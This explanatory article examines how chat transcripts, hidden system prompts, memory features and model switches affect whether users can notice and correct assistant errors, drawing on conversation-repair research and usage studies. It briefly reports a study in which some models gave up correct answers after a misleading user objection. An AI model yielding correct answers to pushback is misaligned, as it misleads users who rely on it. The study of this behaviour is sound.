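# Conversation history as a way to notice and correct errors in AI chat assistants

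## What is a conversation history, and how could it help a user correct an assistant?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. Its replies come from a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. The application displays the user's and the assistant's messages in order and usually saves them. This displayed conversation history is called the transcript, and each message in it, from either side, is called a turn.

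Chat assistants get facts wrong, misread questions and fail to follow instructions. A user who suspects a mistake can scroll up, reread the exact words and object, whereas a listener in a spoken conversation has to rely on memory. The transcript could therefore work as a safeguard against errors, depending partly on what the software does with the messages and partly on how people correct one another in conversation. Linguists and psychologists were studying such corrections long before chat assistants existed.

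### How a chat works

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes most chat systems as stateless between turns, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. The only "memory" is the list of messages so far, which the application sends to the model again whenever the user adds to it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the same routine, in which the developer sends the full history, appends the reply, adds the user's next message and sends everything again.

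In an invented example, a user planning a trip to Paris asks an assistant, "Which day does the Louvre close?" The first request to the model contains only that message, labeled as the user's. The assistant replies, "The Louvre closes on Mondays." The museum actually closes on Tuesdays, but the user doesn't know that and asks, "I arrive on Monday and leave early on Wednesday. When should I go?" The second request contains a list of three messages: the user's first question, the assistant's false answer, and the user's new question. The model has only this list to work from, and a reply consistent with it would recommend Tuesday.

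The context is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. In this example, the context and the transcript are the same three messages, but a real context may contain more or less than the transcript. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training text. The reply also counts towards the limit, and because every request repeats the earlier turns, a long conversation steadily fills the window.

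Some services now store the history on their own servers, so developers don't have to resend it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets developers refer to an earlier response by an identifier, but it still charges for all the earlier tokens as input. Anthropic offers a trial version of a similar feature, in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. With either service, the model is still given the conversation as text each time it responds.

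Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* distinguishes knowledge stored during training in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from information in the context. An objection typed into a chat becomes part of the context but does not change the weights. If a user corrects an assistant about which day the Louvre is closed, it may still give the same wrong answer in a new chat, unless the service has a memory feature that carries the correction over.

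The model also has no separate record to check the list against, since the application keeps the record of who said what. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves.

### What a written record adds

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) offers a way to compare a chat with other forms of conversation. It describes grounding as the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. One person says or writes something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The paper lists eight properties of a medium that affect how much work this takes, such as whether the two people can see each other and whether messages arrive at roughly the moment they are produced.

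Two of the eight apply directly to a transcript. A medium has reviewability if people can go back to earlier messages, and revisability if they can rework a message before sending it. Face-to-face and telephone conversation have neither, because speech fades and listeners hear most slips. Letters and email have both. The closest thing to a chat window in 1991 was typed conversation between two computer terminals. Clark and Brennan say it had only reviewability, which was limited because just the last few lines stayed on the screen for a while. A present-day chat has both, since the user can redraft a question before sending it and the whole exchange normally remains available.

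A transcript can act as a safeguard mainly because people can review it. Anyone who could follow the conversation can read the record, whereas most people can't read a program's source code or a log file. The record persists, so a user who begins to doubt an answer ten turns later can still check the original wording. It also includes the user's own messages. If the user in the example had typed "Orsay" instead of "Louvre", Monday would have been the right answer, and the first message would show that the mistake was the user's. A colleague who took no part in the conversation could check this too, and Clark and Brennan mention this use by third parties. The box for the next message is directly below the last reply, so the user can object at once.

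Clark and Brennan also give reasons for caution. People in conversation look for positive evidence of understanding, and a common form is a relevant next turn. Someone who answers a question appropriately, for example, has evidently understood it. The user's request for a sightseeing plan is such a turn. It follows naturally from "The Louvre closes on Mondays" and leaves the statement uncorrected. Grounding has still succeeded, because it requires only that the parties understand each other, and the user can understand the statement even though it is false.

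Correcting an error also takes effort. Clark and Brennan distinguish the cost of a fault from the cost of repairing it and observe that people trade one against the other. Faults "tend to snowball", so there is reason to repair them quickly, as the second question about the Louvre illustrates. But typing takes more effort than speaking, and a user who suspects a small slip may decide it isn't worth another message. Revisability, in Clark and Brennan's sense, ends when the user sends the message. After that, as Barry and Hines put it, current chat interfaces leave a history "that users can read but not fully revise".

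### Who starts a repair and who completes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the standard account of how people deal with trouble in conversation. It is based on a large collection of recorded everyday talk. It uses the word "repair" instead of "correction" because people also stop to search for a name or to rephrase something that contained no error. A repair has a trouble source (the word or phrase at issue), an initiation (somebody signals the trouble) and an outcome (success or failure). Either the original speaker or someone else can initiate the repair, and either can complete it, which gives four combinations.

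| Who starts | Who completes | Recorded speech | A chat (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | "This year, I mean this quarter" | The assistant writes "Mondays" and, in the same reply, "or rather Tuesdays" |
| The listener | The speaker | Dan has said that Al is in; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan replies "Well he was" | The user asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant changes its answer to Tuesdays |
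| The speaker | The listener | One man cannot recall Mr Watts's first name, and another supplies "Dan" | The assistant writes that it is unsure of the day, and the user supplies it |
| The listener | The listener | One person says "playing around", and the other substitutes "fooling around" | The user writes "No, it closes on Tuesdays" |

Some of these combinations are much more common than others. Speakers mostly repair their own talk, and they get the first chance to do so, within the turn that contains the trouble. Listeners usually wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer. When they step in, they tend to point out the trouble and let the speaker fix it, even if they plainly know the answer. For example, Ken says that somebody likes "that waiter over there", Al repeats "Wait-er?", and Ken supplies "Waitress, sorry". Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction,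 by which they mean a regularity in how conversation runs, regardless of what the participants want.

This arrangement changes in an ordinary chat once the assistant's reply ends. The assistant can correct itself while it is producing the reply, but afterward it produces nothing further until the user sends another message. It therefore has no equivalent of the short silence in which a human speaker often has second thoughts. If the reply still contains an error, the user has the next chance to correct it.

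The transcript should make up for some of this. In the recorded conversations, nearly all repairs began within three turns, counting the turn with the problem, and listeners almost always raised a problem in the next turn or not at all. In spoken conversation, it is hard to go back to a problem later. A chat user can quote a sentence from twenty turns back, and so can object for as long as the record exists.

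Speakers and listeners nevertheless leave many errors uncorrected. In the recordings, a cosmetics seller calls a perfume "the newest fragrances" and her customer just murmurs assent. Objections can also be mistaken. When Ben points out some pigeons, Bill says "Quail, I think", and Ben considers this and rejects it. A good conversation partner therefore has to judge whether an objection is sound before accepting it.

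Listeners also have stronger and weaker ways of signalling trouble. "Huh?" shows only that there is a problem, repeating a word locates it, and "You mean...?" proposes a solution. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, applied a similar scale to language models. They gave five models thousands of arithmetic word problems, about half of them unanswerable, and then queried each answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by repeating that question with the model's answer in it, and by proposing a different number, which was always 36 and deliberately misleading. The models reacted very differently, and some gave up correct answers.

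The 1977 account does not fully apply to assistants. Self-correction works well in ordinary talk partly because speakers are the authority on what they meant to say, as Ken is when he knows that he meant the waitress. An assistant that gives the wrong closing day for a museum has made an error about the world, and a prompt to reconsider does not by itself supply the right day. Schegloff and colleagues call repair the "self-righting mechanism" of language in social life, but they had in mind troubles of speaking, hearing and understanding, which take less to repair than factual errors do.

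### Three meanings of transparency

People sometimes call a chat assistant transparent because they can read the whole conversation. Transparency can refer to the outputs (what the assistant replied), the inputs (everything the model received) or the process that turned the inputs into outputs, and a transcript shows these to very different degrees.

A small example in Anthropic's developer guide contains all three. The request includes a multiple-choice question, "What is Latin for ant?", and a separate instruction, in a field called the system prompt, to answer with only the letter of the correct option. The reply is "C". A person using an application built this way would normally see the question and the letter but not the instruction, so they would see all of the output but only part of the input. The process is even less visible. Anthropic counts 32 tokens of output for this one-letter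 answer because the model first generated some reasoning, and the field for that reasoning comes back empty unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI's equivalent returns reasoning in encrypted form by default.

A user may be able to notice an error from the output alone. Someone who knows Paris can see that "Mondays" is wrong. Explaining the error is harder, because the same sentence would appear whether the assistant used an out-of-date web page, confused two museums, or produced a likely-sounding day without a source. The user can object without knowing the cause, but may not know which other answers to distrust.

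### Five steps from an error to a lasting correction

For a user to put an error right by means of the transcript, five things have to happen in order:

1. The application displays the error, or something that reveals it.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user says so.
4. The model replaces the wrong statement with a right one. An apology, or a different wrong answer, does not count.
5. The correction holds, so that later replies follow it.

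In the Louvre example, the first step succeeded and the second failed. If the user had noticed and objected, the assistant might have answered "Tuesdays" but still put the museum on Tuesday in an itinerary six turns later, which would be a failure at the last step.

Each step can look fairly dependable even when the whole sequence is not. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is conditional, so it applies only to the errors that have got through the steps before it.

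| Step | Invented probability | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The application displays the error | 0.9 | 900 |
| The user notices it | 0.4 | 360 |
| The user says so | 0.8 | 288 |
| The model corrects it | 0.55 | 158 |
| The correction holds | 0.8 | 127 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.8, is about 0.13, so roughly one error in eight ends in a lasting correction, even though three of the five steps succeed at least 80% of the time. If all five steps succeeded 90% of the time, about 59% of errors would end in a lasting correction.

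The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so if users notice only 40% of the errors on the screen, the total can't rise above 0.4, whatever else improves. With these numbers, a model that corrected every error users pointed out would raise the total from 0.13 to 0.23. If users instead noticed every error on the screen, the total would rise to 0.32 with the original model.

The steps don't have to be independent for this multiplication to work, but each figure must be conditional on the steps before it, and such figures are hard to obtain. In many experiments, researchers plant an error and state the objection themselves, so they measure the fourth step on errors that real users might never have caught. If the errors that people notice are also easier for models to fix, these experiments will underestimate how often real objections succeed. The calculation also leaves out cases where a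 mistaken objection leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as happened with some of the models that Lachenmaier and colleagues tested.

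## Does the user see everything the model is given?

In the Louvre example, the transcript contained everything the model was given, so anyone could trace the bad advice back to the false statement about Mondays. A developer who sends messages straight to a model, with no system prompt, stored memory or web search, can also see everything the model is given. If nothing in the messages explains an error, the cause is in the model itself.

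The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give the model text that the user didn't write, and they may leave out text that the user supplied. For instance, compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary. Sometimes a different model takes over the conversation.

### System prompts and reminders

Claude's applications put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* in May 2026, this prompt, for example, tells the model the current date and encourages habits such as a fixed format for code snippets. Anthropic has published these prompts since August 2024, when the software developer Willison (2024) welcomed them as a kind of documentation that companies hadn't thought to publish elsewhere.

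A published prompt can explain behaviour that the transcript can't. For example, the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt in Anthropic's documentation included an instruction not to use bullet points or numbered lists in reports and explanations unless the person asked for them. A user who kept getting paragraphs where a list would be clearer could look up the reason and override the instruction by asking for a list. A factual mistake in the prompt would do more harm. If the prompt contained the wrong date, the assistant would miscalculate "next Tuesday", and the user would see nothing on the screen that explained the error.

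A published system prompt may differ from the one the model received. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* stated that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A user with web search turned on therefore can't assume that the model received the same text.

Outsiders have also relied on leaks to learn what ChatGPT is given. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT's memory. For some of the rules on what ChatGPT may store, it relies on a GPT-5 system prompt from a public collection of leaked prompts. Readers of a leaked prompt cannot be sure that it is complete or still in use.

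A provider can also insert text partway through a conversation, for example to remind the model of a rule. In *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, jsynowiec compared the published prompts and found a section labelled "anthropic_reminders" that had not changed since Anthropic introduced it. Users can learn from this section that reminders exist, but not whether one was inserted into their own chat. If an assistant suddenly became more guarded after a harmless question, the user might blame the wording of the question when the cause was an inserted reminder.

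### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

Memory adds information from earlier conversations, so it differs from user to user and can't be found in any published document. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes how users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, such as a preference for 50-minute lessons. Users could read and delete these saved memories in a list in the settings. From September 2024, the chat also displayed a "Memory updated" notice with a link to the list. Memory was therefore easy to inspect even though it was outside the transcript, but users had to know that deleting a chat didn't delete the memories made from it.

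On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations as well. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations* reported that ChatGPT would use both what users had told it to remember and "insights it gleans" from their chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains that a background process called dreaming had begun to go through the chat history and collect relevant information. Users could turn this off or ask ChatGPT what it remembered about them, but the saved list no longer covered everything that could enter the context.

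Memory Sources, which OpenAI introduced on May 5, 2026, was a partial remedy. When ChatGPT has personalized a reply, the user can select an icon below it to see relevant saved memories, past chats and custom instructions (standing guidance the user has written in the settings). Plus and Pro subscribers may also see files and emails from a connected Gmail account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The user can then correct an outdated item, delete it or mark it as not relevant.

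OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped a reply. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the feature, the list may contain only the most relevant past chats, even if ChatGPT searched and used others. The list also disappears when the user shares the conversation through a link, so a colleague who reads the shared chat to check an answer has less information than the user.

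In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the saved list with a memory that updates itself. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's explanation that saved memories often became stale, relied on users to update them and could contradict one another. Users of the new memory get a summary, which they can correct by typing a change or highlighting a passage. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* calls the summary a "high-level view" that may omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Users can return to the older list where that option is available.

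The settings don't control everything either. OpenAI says that turning memory off does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in files, connected apps or the summary.

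### Memory in Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory has changed in the opposite direction, from a summary to separate items. After Anthropic extended memory to all users in March 2026, the application extracted details after each chat and kept them in a running summary, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. By August 2026, it was saving individual topics during the chat, whether or not the user asked, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that users could see everything Claude remembered "topic by topic" and edit or delete it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* stated the same month that memory is on by default for individual plans but does not save sensitive topics unless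 the user turns that on.

*What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) reports that Google added memory to Gemini in February 2025 and personalization a month later. Gemini could search earlier conversations whether or not the user mentioned one, and users who didn't want personalization had to opt out. By May 2026, Personal Intelligence could also draw on Gmail, Photos and YouTube activity, according to *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In a hypothetical example from Google, the system assumed that a user loved golf because his photos showed him at a golf course hundreds of times, but he was there for his son. The user would find no trace of such a mistake in any conversation, because it came from the photos.

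### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Few outsiders have been able to examine what goes into these memories. Dash and colleagues did so using chat records donated by regular ChatGPT users, who obtained them under European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. The researchers searched the records for successful calls to the tool that writes saved memories and found 2,050 entries.

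According to the body of the paper, these entries came from 65 people, in 1,058 conversations. The abstract and an October 2026 report in Mint give the number of people as 80, which is the total whose data Dash and colleagues analysed.

About 96% of the entries were created without a detected request from the user. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in just 84 cases. This search could miss requests phrased differently. The paper's examples of search words are all in English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower. But the search would have had to miss hundreds of requests to change the overall finding that ChatGPT usually decided what to save.

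Another of the paper's main figures is that about 84% of the memories were traceable to what users had said. This figure needs more care because it measures the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text. That share averaged 47% for the message that triggered the entry and rose to 84% when the researchers included the user's whole history and earlier memories. A long history contains so many words that some can match by chance, and an entry can match an earlier memory that was itself wrong.

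The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but isn't what the user said. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 ratings and mostly agreed with the model.

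Most entries, then, reflected the conversations reasonably well, but the study didn't test whether they were still true when ChatGPT used them. It also covered only saved memories, the part of the system users can inspect most easily, and not the information ChatGPT draws from the chat history in the background.

### How an outdated memory spoils an answer

Hindustan Times gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, later tears a knee ligament and never mentions the injury. Suppose this person opens a new chat and asks for a week of dinner ideas. The details below are invented.

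| Part of the context | Text | Where the user can find it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | General instructions and today's date | Not in the chat |
| Memory | "The user is training for a marathon" | In the memory settings, and possibly under Sources |
| User's message | "Plan my dinners for next week" | In the transcript |

The assistant replies with seven large dinners, heavy on pasta and rice. They would suit a runner but are too much for someone resting an injured knee. The transcript consists of the request and the menu, and neither mentions running. The user may not notice that anything is wrong. If they do, they can reread both messages but will probably conclude that the assistant is bad at judging portions.

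Misdiagnosing the error leads to a correction that doesn't fix its cause. If the user writes "That's too much food", the assistant can reduce the portions in this chat, but the memory may stay as it was. If the user asks for breakfasts in another chat a week later, the assistant could suggest the runner's diet again. The correction would last only if it changed the memory.

The user might find the entry by opening Sources. If it isn't there, they could ask the same question in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", an option ChatGPT has offered since at least October 2026, and compare the menus. A big difference would suggest that memory played a part but wouldn't prove it, because a model can give different answers to the same question anyway.

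Automatic updating solves only some of these problems. OpenAI gives the example of a user who returns from Singapore, asks for take-out, and gets a list of restaurants open in Singapore. The new system is meant to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. But a trip has an end date, and if the user never mentions an injury, the software has no information to update from.

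Corrections can also cause trouble when a chatbot saves them to memory. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer quoted in the same newspaper report, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in a travel plan. It then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule or complained about work. He could tell that the chatbot was using the memory because its replies mentioned the divorce. In the marathon example, the only sign of the memory is its effect on the quantities.

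### Searches, tools and files

When an assistant searches the web or uses another program, the application adds the result to the model's context. Users often see only a link or a short label instead of the full text. The sample answers in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, for example, link to the websites of restaurants and attractions after many claims, but don't show the passages the model read. If an assistant said that the Louvre closes on Mondays and linked to a travel guide, the user could open the guide, but it might have changed since the search, and the user couldn't be sure which part the model had received.

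As of October 2026, OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, when it writes a search query. An outdated memory could therefore lead it to the wrong web pages, and its answer would then be wrong for the user even if it reported those pages accurately.

Some inputs are gone by the time the user wants to check them. Since March 2026, users have been able to share their precise location with ChatGPT, which deletes it after using it for a reply. If a user asks for nearby cafés, the names stay in the chat but the location doesn't. If the phone reported the wrong street, the user would see a list of distant cafés and have no record of the location used to find them.

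Files create a different problem, because the user can see the whole document and may assume that the model has read it. In March 2026, ChatGPT began turning long pasted text into attachments for some paying users. In June it extended this to free users and set the threshold at 10,000 characters. OpenAI says this is partly to keep long pastes from using up the context window. An attachment can save space only if some of its text is left out of the context at least some of the time. If a tenant pastes in a long lease and asks whether it allows subletting, the model may not receive the relevant clause and may answer that the lease doesn't mention subletting. The tenant can reduce this risk by selecting "Show in text field", which puts the full text back into the message.

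In the memory study, ChatGPT saved a user's name after a request for a cover letter, and GPT-4o rated the entry as unsupported. The user had uploaded a file with the request, but Dash and colleagues had given GPT-4o only the messages. Anyone who reads a transcript without its attachments may likewise mistake a correct statement for a fabricated one.

### A different model in the same chat

The model behind a conversation can also change while the text stays the same. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on March 11, 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer ones. The same happened to chats with GPT-5.2 on June 12. OpenAI announced both changes in its release notes, but a user who returned to an old chat without reading them could easily have missed the switch. The new model receives the old model's replies as the assistant's own.

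Other switches happen during ordinary use. In March and April 2026, OpenAI introduced two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Instant mini, that take over when users reach their limits on certain larger models. Neither appeared in the model menu as a fallback. A separate setting controls whether ChatGPT can switch from its fast "Instant" mode to a slower one for harder questions. A user who has received nine correct calculations might trust the tenth even though a weaker model produced it.

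Even a model's name isn't a reliable guide to how it will respond. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on June 24, 2026, partly to make it adapt better when users "push back on an answer". The same objection could therefore have had a different effect a day later, under the same model name. Claude's system prompts also differ between models (jsynowiec counted 150 lines for Opus 4.7 and 107 for Haiku 4.5), so a user who switches between them also changes the hidden instructions.

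### Reasons to hide material and reasons to show it

Companies hide different material for different reasons. OpenAI treats the gaps in Memory Sources as a shortcoming and says it will make the list more comprehensive. It says it removes sources from shared chats to keep users in control of their information, which makes sense when a source is a private email. The usual explanation for hiding system prompts is commercial. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* called them the "secret sauce" of AI chat products and normally a "closely guarded secret", though this is a journalist's account and not a company's stated policy.

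Privacy is a good reason to hide a user's emails from other people, but not from the user. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to hide prompts now that Anthropic has published core prompts for two years. Safety reminders are harder to justify showing, because seeing one could reveal to a person with bad intentions which message triggered it.

Ireri argues for disclosure on grounds of consent. She wants companies to state what they store, in which categories and for what purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information "like your health details", which she considers inadequate because it doesn't define what else counts as sensitive. The data from Dash and colleagues support her concern. About 7% of the entries contained information in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often about health, although some users may have asked ChatGPT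 to save it.

There is also the practical argument that people can't allow for an influence they don't know about. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the newspaper that memory "definitely steers" the results and that "we don't really know how much". He keeps it turned off, as does Mike Taylor, a technology consultant who wants to know exactly what is shaping the replies he gets. They give up personalized answers in return for a more complete transcript.

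A short list of what went into a particular reply would be more useful to someone trying to correct an error than hundreds of lines of general instructions. ChatGPT's closest feature to this is Memory Sources, but its list is incomplete, and users can easily assume that anything missing from it wasn't used. If the injured runner opened it, found nothing about marathons and ruled out memory as the cause, they would go back to arguing about portions.

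## Do people check what an assistant tells them?

An error on the screen can lead to a correction only if the user notices it and says so. Most people know that assistants make mistakes, and most say they check the answers. They challenge the assistant much less often in conversations, partly because they do some of their checking elsewhere.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The respondents matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. About 70% said that generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does.

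The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked results. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least some of the time. Only 13% said they always checked, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

A quarter of the 890 said they compared results with other sources. They mostly used search engines and websites, and some followed the links in the answer. A few compared answers from several AI tools or asked someone who knew the subject. Others read the answer through for relevance, grammar and tone, which would not catch a wrong date. The quarter is a minimum because people volunteered these details, and someone who wrote only "yes" may have used a search engine too.

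Among those who didn't check, some used AI only for entertainment or for tasks that hardly mattered. Some said that checking took up the time they were using AI to save. Others trusted it because it had been right before or because they believed it drew on "the entire internet". A few had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew. Past accuracy is a reasonable basis for checking less, but people who have stopped checking will count every unnoticed error as a success, so their trust can keep growing whether or not the assistant is accurate.

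Respondents found a prompt to verify results more helpful than a general warning. They marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful, and "Verify the results" received four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes" in the same notice. Some respondents asked how they were supposed to check. Kelley and colleagues recommend specific advice on checking rather than repeated reminders of something most people already know. The exercise measured which phrases people liked, not whether they checked more after reading them.

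The 75% figure may well overstate how careful people are. Respondents had just answered questions about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, which could have encouraged them to describe themselves as careful. "At least some of the time" also includes someone who checks one answer in fifty. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may misunderstand questions or give whatever answer takes the least effort, and that opinions may have changed since May 2025. Nobody compared the answers with what the same people did in their chats.

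### What users do in the chat

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 multi-turn conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use, including questioning Claude's reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context.

In about 86% of the conversations, users refined or built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. They questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in these conversations as in the others, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the difference at 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply that users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 3% of conversations without refinement (14.7 ÷ 4.6) and about 18% of those with it, or roughly 16% of all the conversations. The same calculation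 for pointing out missing context gives about 20%.

When Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, which happened in 12% of conversations, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic suggests that work that looks finished may seem not to need questioning. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, and that users may test code by running it somewhere else. The labels cover only what people typed, so they don't capture checks that users make silently, such as comparing a claim with what they already know and being satisfied.

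These figures are compatible with the survey. If every user challenged the assistant in one conversation out of six, they could all truthfully say that they checked at least sometimes, even though five out of six conversations would contain no challenge.

Two smaller studies provide more detail on the challenges themselves. The first, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), is a linguistics thesis on how users respond to errors they recognize. It draws on 24 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Some users stated the right answer, bluntly or politely. When ChatGPT gave the asteroid Perdix the number 11195, one user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Others tested ChatGPT with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had hallucinated (made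 something up), or complained. The complaint in the title came from someone who had asked for a laptop's driver page and kept getting links that didn't work.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, covering 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. In one chat, ChatGPT calculated the mean of some scores as 11. The student wrote "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologized and confirmed the student's figure. The student then went straight on to the next question.

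Other students put in far more work. One spent much of a 141-turn session submitting deliberately faulty R commands to see which ones ChatGPT would catch. Such effort may discourage people from using an assistant. Students tended to use ChatGPT less in the week after they had needed to rephrase requests or had expressed frustration, but this is weak evidence because the statistical model included 42 kinds of message and only 36 students. The pattern would fit Clark and Brennan's point about the effort that repairs take.

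### Errors that leave no trace

Neither study can show how often users notice errors, because a conversation with an unnoticed error looks like any other. Erdal found most of the 24 exchanges by searching for places where ChatGPT had apologized in two consecutive replies, and others by searching users' messages for words such as "wrong" and "actually". If ChatGPT had given the wrong asteroid number to someone who believed it, the chat would have contained neither an objection nor an apology, and the searches would have missed it. Ammari and colleagues took their examples from students whose use of ChatGPT was long-lasting or increasing, and they warn against using the examples to estimate how often repair works.

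Even when a user notices an error, a count of corrections can miss it. One user in Erdal's data asked for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT described a case about the sterilization of a woman without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, received much the same paragraph and left. Half a minute later, the user opened a new chat, got a different false account and this time objected. Erdal could connect the two chats because they came from the same internet address, but someone who read only the first would find no correction.

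A log may also contain challenges to correct answers. The student who tested the R commands also insisted several times on the wrong option in a statistics question.

Even if every challenge were correct, very different numbers of errors could produce the same number of challenges. In a hypothetical example, 30 challenges could come from 60 errors if users noticed half and challenged all of those, or from 600 errors if users noticed a tenth and challenged half of those.

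Counting errors requires judging the answers whether or not the user complained. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, attempted this with 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Three AI models tagged each conversation for signals such as an expression of frustration, and one of them then used the tags to classify whether something had gone wrong. It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in 9%.

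The 79% is a poor guide to how often users miss errors. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user never reacted to the reply in writing. Among conversations with more turns, the share without any sign of a problem was 50%. Some of those users may have seen the error and closed the window. A "failure" could also be an accurate reply that missed what the user wanted. The labels are uncertain too. Two AI models agreed on 94% of cases when they worked from the tags and on 86% when they read the transcripts directly, but both could be wrong even where they agreed.

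Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This was almost inevitable, because each test was one prompt and one reply, with no user present to object. The tests show that the models improved, but not whether people have become better at catching their errors.

A log's contents depend heavily on who the user is. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

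| Rated skill of the user | Conversations with a failure | Share of failures that were visible | Visible failures per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 24% | 12% | About 3 |
| Highest | 64% | 59% | About 38 |

Counting only visible failures exaggerates how much more often skilled users run into trouble. The most skilled users had visible failures about 13 times as often as the least skilled, but they had failures of any kind less than three times as often, and some of that gap may reflect the harder tasks they took on. However, the model that rated skill treated refining and questioning replies as evidence of it, which partly guaranteed that skilled users would have more visible failures. The table therefore can't show that training people to use AI would make them notice more failures.

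### How to measure detection

Researchers could measure directly whether people check what an assistant tells them by giving them an ordinary task, such as planning a trip, with an assistant whose replies contain errors planted at random points. They wouldn't warn participants beforehand, since people told to look for errors will probably look harder than usual. They would record objections and outside searches, and ask at the end which statements each person had doubted.

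Suppose participants see 100 planted errors, doubt 40 of them and object to 25 of those 40. The detection rate is 40%, and participants object to 63% of the errors they notice. The researchers would also need to know how often participants doubted correct statements. If they doubted 40% of those as well, a doubted statement would be no more likely to be wrong than any other.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself, and people may care less about a made-up task, such as planning a trip they will never take. Researchers could instead draw a random sample of replies from real conversations, have experts check every claim, and ask the users soon afterward which claims they had believed. This would be slow and would require the users' cooperation, but it would cover the errors people actually encounter. Experiments on persuasion and trust mostly need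 the control that planted errors give, though.

### Errors the transcript can expose on its own

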